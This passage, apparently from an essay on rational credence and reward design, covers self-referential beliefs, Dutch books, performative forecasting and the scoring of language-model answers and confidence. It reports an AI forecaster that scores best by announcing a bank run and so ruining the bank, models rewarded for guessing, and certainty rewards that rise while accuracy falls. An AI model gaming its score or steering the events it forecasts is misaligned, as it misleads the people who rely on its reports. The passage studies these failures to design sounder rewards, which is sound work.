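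However, coherent credences don't fully protect her from bookmakers here. If her credence in X is 1/2 or more, a bookmaker who knows this can sell her a ticket on X, which is certain to lose. If it is lower, he can buy one from her, and she will certainly have to pay out. Campbell-Moore finds that any credal state is open to a Dutch book in this setting. By Briggs's test, the bookmaker's single bet doesn't reveal incoherence, because she would win it in a world where she had a suitable credence in X, whereas the two tickets that Caie's pair leads her to buy do, because they lose together in every world.

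Campbell-Moore's reply to Caie is that his rule has consequences much harder to accept than this one. It judges a set of credences only by its accuracy in the world that would result from having them, and this can require people to:

- give different credences to logically equivalent sentences
- have negative credences
- be uncertain what their own credences are

The sentence "X and X" shows how the first of these can happen. It means the same as X, but X is only about her credence in X, not her credence in "X and X". Under Caie's rule, she should therefore keep credence 1/2 in X. This makes X false, so she should have credence 0 in "X and X".

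Ordinary accuracy arguments rule out negative credences, but this rule can lead to them. An invented example is the sentence "My credence in this sentence is above −0.1 and no higher than 1/2." If she is limited to credences between 0 and 1, her best choice is 1/2, which makes the sentence true and has a penalty of 0.25. A credence of −0.1 would make it false, with a penalty of only 0.01.

Campbell-Moore also shows that what someone should believe under the rule depends on how inaccuracy is measured, whereas the usual argument for coherence works with a wide class of measures. Suppose one person's two credences have errors of 0.5 and 0, and another's have errors of 0.3 and 0.3. The first person is less inaccurate if the measure adds up the errors (0.5 against 0.6), but more inaccurate if it adds up their squares (0.25 against 0.18). When a self-referential sentence forces someone to choose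 between pairs like these, which pair she should choose depends on the measure.

Campbell-Moore proposes instead that a person should judge possible credences from the perspective of the credences she already has. As with Alice and that boss, no single credence in X passes this test if she knows what her credence is. Campbell-Moore makes progress by allowing imprecise credences, which are sets of probabilities. Suppose that someone's credence in X is the set containing 0 and 1. A credence of 0 would make X true, so she should move to 1, and a credence of 1 would make X false, so she should move to 0. These moves swap the two members and leave the set unchanged, so it is a kind of fixed point.

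Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, recommends suspending judgment about sentences like X. But Laila's classmate found that having no opinion settled what Laila would do. Similarly, someone with no credence in X doesn't have a credence below 1/2, so X as stated is false, and she can work this out. Suspending judgment therefore has to involve more than lacking a credence.

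A simpler way to stay coherent is to be slightly unsure of one's own credence. If a person can't tell whether her credence in X is just above or just below 1/2, she can coherently be about 50% confident in X. Something similar happens with logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical claims and revise them as they do more computation. *Logical Induction* (2016) considers a sentence that says the algorithm's own future probability for that sentence will be below 0.5. The sentence's present probability is very low conditional on the future probability being exactly 0.5, but roughly 0.5 conditional on the future probability being extremely close to 0.5. Since people know their own credences much less precisely than this, sentences like X probably don't force them to be incoherent.

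In *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, Caie is unsure whether such results refute the accuracy rules or are surprising discoveries about rationality. He also raises a different difficulty for the rules. To find the best credences, a person needs opinions about how accurate each option would be if she adopted it. In many cases she can't conceive of all the relevant possibilities, so her options have no well-defined expected accuracy. The rules may then permit every credence, forbid every credence, or give no verdict.

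Carr thinks that examples like X favour neither side, because the person's credences are either incoherent, or unstable once she knows what they are, and both options are unattractive. But nothing in probability theory forces anyone to adopt Caie's pair. The pair does violate the theory, and the person would adopt it to lower her penalty by 0.25.

### Changing one's price without news

The sales manager's bonus for confidence gave her a reason to raise her credence in a renewal from 0.6 to 0.7 without learning anything about the client. Suppose that she will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the client renews, at whatever price equals her credence. On Monday, she sells one for 60 cents. On Tuesday, after raising her credence, she buys it back for 70 cents. She has lost 10 cents whether or not the client renews. If she keeps raising her credence, judging each increase by her latest credence,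 until she is certain, a trader who waits can sell the ticket back to her for $1, and she loses 40 cents.

Her credences are coherent on both days, but she has violated conditionalisation, because nothing she learned justified the change. A trader can exploit the change only if he knows which way her credence will move. He couldn't exploit the walker, whose credence in rain was as likely to fall as to rise when she opened her curtains.

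A manager who goes back to her notes each time doesn't drift, but she isn't safe either. Suppose that she always adds 0.1 to the credence her evidence supports, so she starts at 0.7. The client is about to call, and the call will be encouraging with chance 0.8 if he is going to renew and 0.4 if he isn't. Her current credences imply that the call will be encouraging with probability

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68,

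and that if it is, her credence in renewal should become 0.56/0.68, or about 0.824. Her evidence would then support 0.75, however, so by her own rule she will adopt 0.85. A trader who knows this can proceed as follows:

1. Before the call, he buys from her a ticket worth $100 on renewal for $82.35, on the condition that the sale is cancelled if the call isn't encouraging.
2. He also sells her a ticket that pays $2.65 if the call is encouraging, for $1.80.
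3. If the call is encouraging, he sells the first ticket back to her for $85.

After an encouraging call, she loses $2.65 on the first ticket and wins $2.65 on the second, for which she paid $1.80. After any other call, she loses the $1.80. She considered each of these trades fair when she made it.

Mayraz's optimist would escape this scheme, because multiplying the odds by a fixed factor gives the same credence whether she does it before or after updating on the news. But she could lose money if her stakes changed. Suppose she sells a ticket on the renewal for 60 cents and then inherits shares that will rise if the client renews. If her new hopes multiply the odds by 1.5, her credence rises to 0.69, and she loses 9 cents by buying the ticket back for 69. Brunnermeier and Parker's agent avoids such losses because she chooses her credences only once.

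Someone who expects her beliefs to drift hasn't yet made a mistake. If the manager realises on Monday that the bonus will affect her, she can calculate that a ticket bought for 70 cents on Tuesday will lose her 10 cents on average. She should be willing to pay up to 10 cents to stop herself from buying it.

The sure loss is less damaging if changing the credence also changes the facts. Suppose Bob's credence that he can jump a chasm is 0.6, and he sells a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if he succeeds. He then makes himself certain and buys the ticket back for $1. He has lost 40 cents, but he will now get across. He could have avoided the loss by choosing his credence before trading. The change violates conditionalisation, because Bob learned nothing that favoured success over failure, but it can be worth the 40 cents.

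### Paying not to know

In ordinary decision theory, free information never lowers a person's expected utility, since she can always ignore it. Before the walker opens her curtains, her best plan is to leave the umbrella at home, with an expected utility of 6. If she looks, half the time she will see clouds and take the umbrella, for a utility of 5. The other half of the time she will see a clear sky, which lowers her credence in rain to 0.2. She will then leave the umbrella at home, for an expected utility of 8. The average is 6.5, so looking raises her expected utility by 0.5.

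Now suppose she also values peace of mind, which is worth 2 to her if her credence in rain is below 1/2 and nothing otherwise. With the curtains closed, her credence is 0.4 and her total is 8. If she looks, she has only a 1/2 chance of keeping her peace of mind, so her expected total is 6.5 + 1 = 7.5. She would therefore give up as much as 0.5 to leave the curtains closed, even though looking would help her choose.

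This depends on how her pleasure varies with her credence. If her pleasure rose in direct proportion to her credence in a dry day, looking wouldn't change that pleasure on average, because the credence is equally likely to rise or fall by 0.2. She would then have no reason to avoid the information.

Avoiding information is bad for her decisions, but it doesn't violate probability theory. Conditionalisation determines what she should believe after she has looked, but it doesn't require her to look. The man with the atlas could also leave it closed without breaking the rule.

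It is harder to explain how a person with a chosen belief could decide to avoid information. Suppose a patient is certain that her test result will be good when there is a 95% chance that it will be bad. She expects the test to confirm her belief, so she has no reason to fear it. Only someone who uses the accurate probability can see that the test will probably contradict her belief. To decide to avoid the test for that reason, she would need access to the probability that her chosen belief was supposed to replace.

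### What bets reveal

A person who values her beliefs is also harder for others to understand, because economists and philosophers often infer credences from choices. In *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, Elliott (2017) uses "preference functionalism" to mean the view that credences can be characterised largely or entirely in terms of preferences. Savage's theorem seems to support this view, because exactly one probability function fits preferences that satisfy his axioms.

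Elliott points out that this uniqueness depends on assuming that the person maximises expected utility and that her credences are probabilities. Even then, the theorem shows only that the function fits her preferences. Concluding that it also describes her beliefs requires another premise, which is doubtful for someone who cares about her beliefs for their own sake. An observer who saw the walker ignore a free look at the sky might conclude that she was already sure of the weather, because an ordinary decision maker ignores free information only if it couldn't improve her choice.

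Savage's theorem also doesn't cover many of the beliefs that a person might want to choose. It assigns probabilities only to sets of states, not to the agent's own acts or to outcomes that depend on them, such as Bob's landing on the other side. Some philosophers welcome this because they think people can't have credences about what they will do while they are still deciding. Elliott finds their view implausible and poorly supported. Their view is also incompatible with FixDT, in which an agent decides to take an umbrella by becoming certain that she will.

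If a bet affects how a person feels, her betting prices can make coherent credences look incoherent. Suppose that a patient has credence 0.6 that she will recover and 0.4 that she won't. A ticket that pays $100 if she recovers is worth $60 to her as a bet, but owning it also cheers her up, which she values at $15, so she will pay $75 for it. She will also pay $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if she doesn't recover. If she buys both, she spends $115 to receive $100. Her credences add up to 1, and the extra $15 is what she paid to feel better. An observer who took her prices as her credences would wrongly conclude that they add up to 1.15 and that she had fallen for a Dutch book.

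## How to reward forecasts without rewarding overconfidence

An observer who wants to know someone's probabilities can ask her for forecasts and pay her according to their accuracy, instead of inferring the probabilities from what she buys. With a strictly proper score, she does best by stating her real credence, as long as her forecast doesn't affect the event. Public forecasts often do affect the event, because people act on them. Training language models by reward raises a different problem, since the usual rewards aren't proper scores.

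### Forecasts that change the event

Suppose a toy maker pays a consultant by the Brier score to forecast whether a new toy will sell out. Shops read the forecast and give the toy more space if it looks promising, so a forecast of q makes the chance of selling out 0.2 + 0.5q. The same formula applied to the student who chose a credence about her exam for accuracy alone, and again only a forecast of 0.4 matches the chance it produces. But if the consultant forecasts 0, the chance falls to 0.2 and her expected penalty falls from 0.24 to 0.20. She can therefore expect to earn more from a forecast that is 20 percentage points too low and halves the toy's chance of selling out.

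Her task is easier than the student's because she only has to state the number. She can say 0 while her actual credence is 0.2, so the difficulty of believing something for a reward doesn't protect her client.

Most work on scoring rules assumes that this problem doesn't arise. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, drops the assumption and shows that strictly proper scores can then reward experts for manipulating the world. Chan also constructs a simple class of scores that avoids this in a model that includes audits.

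*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the same problem in machine learning, where a model's predictions may change the data it later has to predict, as when loan applicants may change their behaviour to suit the model that assesses them. A prediction is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected penalty, taking its own effects into account. It is performatively stable if it is the best response to the outcomes it produces. In the toy example, 0 is optimal and 0.4 is stable.

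Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, ask how far apart the two can be. For a single event and the Brier score, the answer follows from the formula for the expected penalty, (q − f)² + f(1 − f), where f is the chance that the forecast produces. If f′ is the slope of the response function, the penalty changes with q at the rate

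2(q − f) + f′(1 − 2q).

Unless the best forecast is 0 or 1, this rate is zero there, so

q − f = f′ × (q − 1/2).

The forecaster's error is the slope multiplied by the distance of her forecast from 1/2. Suppose the shops react less, so the chance is 0.24 + 0.2q. The stable forecast is 0.3, but the consultant does best by forecasting about 0.233, which makes the chance about 0.287. Her error is about 5 percentage points, even though moving her forecast by 10 points moves the chance by only 2.

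Errors like this are normal. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the response function is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth distribution, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the chance it produces, except possibly at the extremes. They also simulated forecasts over five outcomes with 948 random response functions, and the error averaged 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared gaps between forecast and chance. Overstating one outcome's probability by 7 percentage points and understating another's by 7 gives an error of about that size.

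One of their examples is a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if a run looks likely. For a forecast q, the chance of a run is

q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9),

so the fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The Brier penalties work out as follows:

| Forecast of a run | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a run | 0.081 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.946 |
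| Expected penalty | 0.081 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.054 |

The system gets its best score by announcing that a run is certain. The announcement is nearly accurate, and it ruins the bank.

### Getting forecasts that match the outcome

If the event has only two outcomes, a different proper score can shrink the error. The Brier score lets the consultant gain a lot by making the outcome more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues use scores whose stakes grow exponentially with the forecast, which makes that gain as small as the designer likes compared with the penalty for misstating the chance. But the stakes are then very uneven. To keep the error within 2 percentage points when the slope may be as high as 0.5, the penalty for a small misstatement has to be about 65 times as large near 2/3 as near 1/2. A person paid this way would hardly care about forecasts near 1/2, and a model trained this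 way might be bad at them. Every proper score that guarantees a small error has a version of this defect. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

Retraining works for any number of outcomes, under suitable conditions. Each season, the designer adjusts the forecaster to fit last season's results, as if the forecast had not influenced them. In the toy example, a forecast that starts at 0 moves to 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, halving its distance from 0.4 each time. Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which retraining converges to a stable point whose penalty is close to the minimum. In the toy example, the penalty at the stable point is 0.24, and the minimum is 0.20.

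This works better for a machine-learned forecaster than for the consultant. The designer controls how the machine changes, and an update that fits past results doesn't depend on how the next forecast will affect sales. The consultant can foresee that effect, so if her employer pays her by her total score, she will still forecast 0.

Retraining also leaves the choice of fixed point to chance. As with the migraine patient, the newspaper's final forecast depends on which side of the repelling fixed point it starts. If its first forecast of a bank run is slightly below 0.6, it ends up at 0.1, and if slightly above, at 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues count this as a safety advantage because the system isn't selecting an outcome to serve any goal, though depositors might prefer that someone choose the outcome.

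They discuss two more ways to get forecasts near a fixed point. One is to train a forecaster to have low regret, meaning it could not have scored much better with other forecasts if the chances had stayed as they were. The other is to use a prediction market with many small traders. No trader can move the price much, so none gains much from taking her own influence into account.

Armstrong and O'Rorke, whom Oesterheld and colleagues cite, would remove the influence by having the system predict a situation in which its forecast has no effect. The toy maker could lock some forecasts in a drawer and pay only for those. If the consultant couldn't tell which forecasts the shops would see, she would then have no reason to distort any of them. But her honest forecast would be the chance if no shop reads it, and publishing it could change that chance, for example from 0.3 to 0.35.

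A forecast that matches the chance it produces may still be of little use. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can be calibrated in this sense and still have the highest possible expected penalty. For example, if Bob at the chasm has credence 1/2 that he will make the jump, he is right about his chance, but the result is as hard to predict as it can be.

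### Grades that give no credit for doubt

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token. When developers train a model by reward, they have it answer many questions, score the answers, and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model's answer to a factual question doesn't change the fact, so the scoring problem above doesn't arise. Usually, a correct answer gets one point and any other response gets zero.

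Under this score, an answer with any chance p of being right earns p on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares two imaginary models. Model A answers "I don't know" when it is unsure, and Model B is identical except that it always guesses. Suppose both models can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing, and a guess at any of the others is right 10% of the time. Model B then scores 64 to Model A's 60, but makes 36 false statements while Model A makes none.

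Real models behave like Model B. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Such errors originate before grading. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage. Grading then determines whether the model guesses or declines to answer when it doesn't know.

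They think that adding more tests for false statements will not solve the problem as long as the best-known tests reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and HLE.

The simplest change is to give some credit, a, for "I don't know". Guessing then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if p is above a. With a = 0.25, Model A would score 70 and Model B would still score 64. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained several models with such a credit. Moderate credits considerably reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

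But if a model gets too much credit for declining to answer, it does better by declining questions it would probably have answered correctly. Any single value for the credit also suits only some users. A doctor may want only answers that are at least 95% likely to be right, while someone doing a crossword would welcome a 30% guess. A stated probability serves both of them if it is accurate.

### Rewarding a model for its own certainty

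Checking answers is expensive, and some researchers have tried to do without it by rewarding models for being certain. The idea isn't absurd, because models tend to be less certain when they are wrong. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a measure called self-certainty. At each token, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's probabilities from a uniform distribution, and the reward is the average over the whole answer. If there were only two possible tokens, the divergence at each position would be

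−½[ln 2p + ln 2(1 − p)],

where p is the probability of one of them. This is 0 when p is 0.5, 0.51 when p is 0.9, and 1.61 when p is 0.99. The correct answer doesn't appear anywhere in the formula.

Zhao and colleagues trained small models from the Qwen2.5 family on 7,500 mathematics problems. For each problem, a model wrote seven answers, and training favoured those with above-average self-certainty. The table compares the results for a model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) with those of more conventional training on the same problems:

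| Reward | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH500 (harder maths) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | CRUXEval-O (predicting program output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answer | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Rewarding certainty worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers in mathematics, and better in programming, which the training problems didn't cover. Some of the improvement may have come from tidier writing. Before training, a smaller Qwen model often produced repetitive text and solved 0.2% of the GSM8K problems. After training on self-certainty, it solved 71.1%.

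He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both why such rewards help at first and why they stop helping. Their main example is the reward for giving the model's own most common answer. If training ran to its optimum with that reward held constant, it would multiply the odds of the most common answer by a fixed factor. Real training goes only part of the way at each step, but then it repeats. Suppose that a model gives a certain wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 35% of the time, and that each round doubles the odds of the most common answer:

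| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the wrong answer | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

If the right answer had been slightly more common at the start, the same process would have made the model almost always right. This kind of training reinforces whichever answer the model already gives most often. Caplin and Leahy's wishful thinker multiplied her odds in the same way each time she saw a worthless signal, and the sales manager who judged by her latest credence gradually became certain for a similar reason.

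To see whether this happens in practice, He and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on 25 problems, one at a time. The reward was the probability the model gave to its own text. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model had preferred at the start, whether right or wrong. In the other three, the preferred answer changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Training on problems the model mostly got wrong could still help it with others. After training on any one of six such problems, it learned to solve two new ones, presumably because its confidence was a better guide to the right answer on those two.

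On a large set of problems, rewarding common answers at first worked as well as rewarding correct ones, or better. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. He et al. tuned the settings for five rewards based on certainty or agreement, and nearly every version eventually deteriorated. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 training steps.

How a model fails depends on the reward. A model rewarded for the total probability of its answer learns to write very short answers, since each extra token lowers the total. A model rewarded for low average uncertainty per token repeats itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. Rewards for self-certainty and for common answers deteriorated more slowly in this study, but *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found a rapid collapse on programming tasks. With rewards for certainty, answers shrank from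 about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, compared with about 5,300 with a conventional reward. Self-certainty rose from 23.8 to between 30.6 and 36.2, but problem-solving did not improve.

Limiting the size of each update doesn't remove the danger. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) gives an example with a three-token vocabulary in which accuracy improves briefly and then collapses, even though the updates are bounded. *Two is better than one* (2026) finds that rewarding self-certainty alone led to stock answers of about 100 tokens, and proposes adding a reward for agreement among the model's answers. This may well prevent stock answers, but both rewards come from the model's own output, so neither can correct an error that the model makes confidently and consistently.

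He et al. suggest using such rewards only on small sets of problems, where training changes the model less, and using outside checks for longer training. For instance, a computer can run a program to see whether it works, and this check stays just as reliable however confident the model becomes.

### Adding a penalty for misplaced confidence

If the developer can check answers, she can also reward accurate confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have a model state an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty for q. If the answer has chance p of being right, the expected reward is

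p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

For any given answer, the model does best by stating q = p, which gives it an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The Brier penalty would not be enough by itself. A model could avoid it completely by giving an answer that was sure to be wrong, with a stated probability of 0. Adding a point for correctness removes this temptation, but the result depends on which proper score the developer adds. The table gives the expected reward for an honest probability:

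| Chance that the answer is right | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty alone | 0 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 0 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic penalty, a model whose best answer is less than about 65% likely to be right would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer. Damani and colleagues prove that a suitably weighted correctness reward removes this incentive for bounded proper scores, but their proof doesn't cover the logarithmic score, which is unbounded.

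The weight k on the Brier penalty also matters. An honest model earns (1 − k)p + kp². If k is above 1, this is negative for small p, so the model can earn more on hard questions by deliberately answering wrongly. At k = 1, it has little incentive to improve on such questions. Raising its chance of being right from 0.05 to 0.15 earns it only 0.02, while going from 0.85 to 0.95 earns 0.18. A developer who mainly wants progress on hard problems might choose a smaller k, since reporting honest probabilities still earns the most at any positive weight.

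Damani and colleagues tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so that many questions were hard or impossible to answer from the text. Another version trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten bands by stated probability and averaged the gap between the stated probability and the share of right answers, giving more weight to bands with more answers. They then repeated the measurements on tasks that the models hadn't trained on:

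| Training | Accuracy, trained tasks | Calibration error, trained tasks | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths: none | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Maths: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
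| Maths: correctness and Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The model trained for correctness on HotpotQA seems to have given almost every answer a confidence near 100%. It was wrong 37% of the time, so if it had always stated 100%, its calibration error would have been 0.37. Its calibration improved on HotpotQA only because it got more answers right. On other tasks, its accuracy barely changed and its calibration got worse.

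Adding the Brier penalty barely reduced accuracy on the trained tasks and greatly reduced overconfidence. But a well-calibrated model doesn't necessarily assign higher probabilities to its right answers than to its wrong ones. If the model had stated 62% for every answer on HotpotQA, it would also have been calibrated, with an average Brier penalty of about 0.24. Its actual penalty was 0.21, so its probabilities were only modestly more informative than a constant.

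The model also wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty before stating a probability. When Damani and colleagues left this step out, calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. The model rewarded only for correctness had an error of 0.37, and prompting it to write such an analysis reduced that only to 0.34, so the reward evidently mattered more than the instruction.

An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still large. The model sometimes gave several incompatible answers to the same question high probabilities that added up to more than 1. Someone who traded on such probabilities would be open to a Dutch book. The reward scores one answer at a time, so it doesn't directly penalise this inconsistency. All of these experiments used fairly small models, and the effects may differ in size in much larger ones.

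### Whether a stated probability is a belief

When a language model writes "80%", that number may not have much to do with how the model otherwise behaves. The developer could look instead at the probabilities the model gives to its tokens, but these measure how likely it is to write an answer, not how likely the answer is to be right. If the model has already settled on an answer in its reasoning, it will be almost certain to write that answer at the end. Damani and colleagues found that token probabilities were badly overconfident for this reason, with a calibration error of 0.36 on HotpotQA. Still, a right answer had a higher token probability than a wrong one 72% of the time. The same model's stated probabilities did no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so they left out useful information that the token probabilities contained.

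Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, compare what models state with what they do. They gave models descriptions of patients, asked for the probability of a disease, and separately asked for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability is what guides the decision, it should pass two tests:

- Among patients with the same stated probability, the decision should reveal nothing more about who has the disease.
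- As the stated probability rises, decisions should shift towards those that are better for someone who has the disease.

Suppose a model states a 30% chance of disease for each of 200 patients and orders further treatment for 100 of them. If 45 of the treated patients and 15 of the others have the disease, the 30% was right on average, but the model's decisions used information that its stated probability left out. Yamin and colleagues found such discrepancies across four medical settings, although they were small for the strongest models.

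The method has the advantage of not assuming what the model's preferences are. It also uses both statements and choices, since choices alone couldn't reveal Augias and Barreto's wishful thinker. But passing the tests doesn't prove that a probability is a belief, because a model that stated random numbers and made random decisions would pass the first test.

The tests also can't show whether a belief is distorted. Brunnermeier and Parker's gambler acts on her credence of 0.824 as she should if it were accurate, so her statements and bets would agree. Only her record of wins and losses would show that she is too optimistic. Similarly, if a badly chosen reward made a model overconfident in both its words and its actions, its developer would have to test calibration separately.

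### Choosing a reward and checking it

A designer first has to settle whether people will act on the forecasts in ways that affect the event. If they will, she has to decide whether she wants forecasts of the event's probability after publication or of what it would have been without publication. If they won't, a proper score is safe in principle, and she only has to choose how much to reward right answers and how much to reward accurate confidence.

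To detect failure, the designer needs evidence that plays no part in the reward, such as questions with known answers that she never uses in training. She should not rely on the reward itself, because the self-certainty reward kept rising as the models got worse, and the consultant's score improves when she misleads the shops.

| Choice | Main risk | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Proper score for published forecasts | The forecaster makes the event easier to predict | Forecasts move towards 0 or 1, and events differ when forecasts stay unpublished |
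| Retraining on past results | The forecasts settle at a harmful fixed point, or never settle | Forecasts are accurate, but a different starting forecast leads to better outcomes |
| Scoring only unpublished forecasts | The forecasts describe a world in which nobody reads them | Unpublished forecasts are calibrated and published ones are not |
| One point for a right answer | Guessing | The model hardly ever says "I don't know", even to unanswerable questions |
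| Credit for "I don't know" | Too much caution | The model declines questions that it used to answer correctly |
| Reward for certainty or agreement | Confident errors grow stronger | The reward rises while accuracy on known answers falls, often with very short or repetitive text |
| Correctness with a Brier penalty | Calibration doesn't carry over to new tasks, or the penalty has too much weight | Probabilities of rival answers add up to more than 1, or the model gives obviously wrong answers with probability 0 |
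| Relying on stated probabilities | The statements leave out what guides decisions | Decisions predict outcomes better than the stated probabilities do alone |
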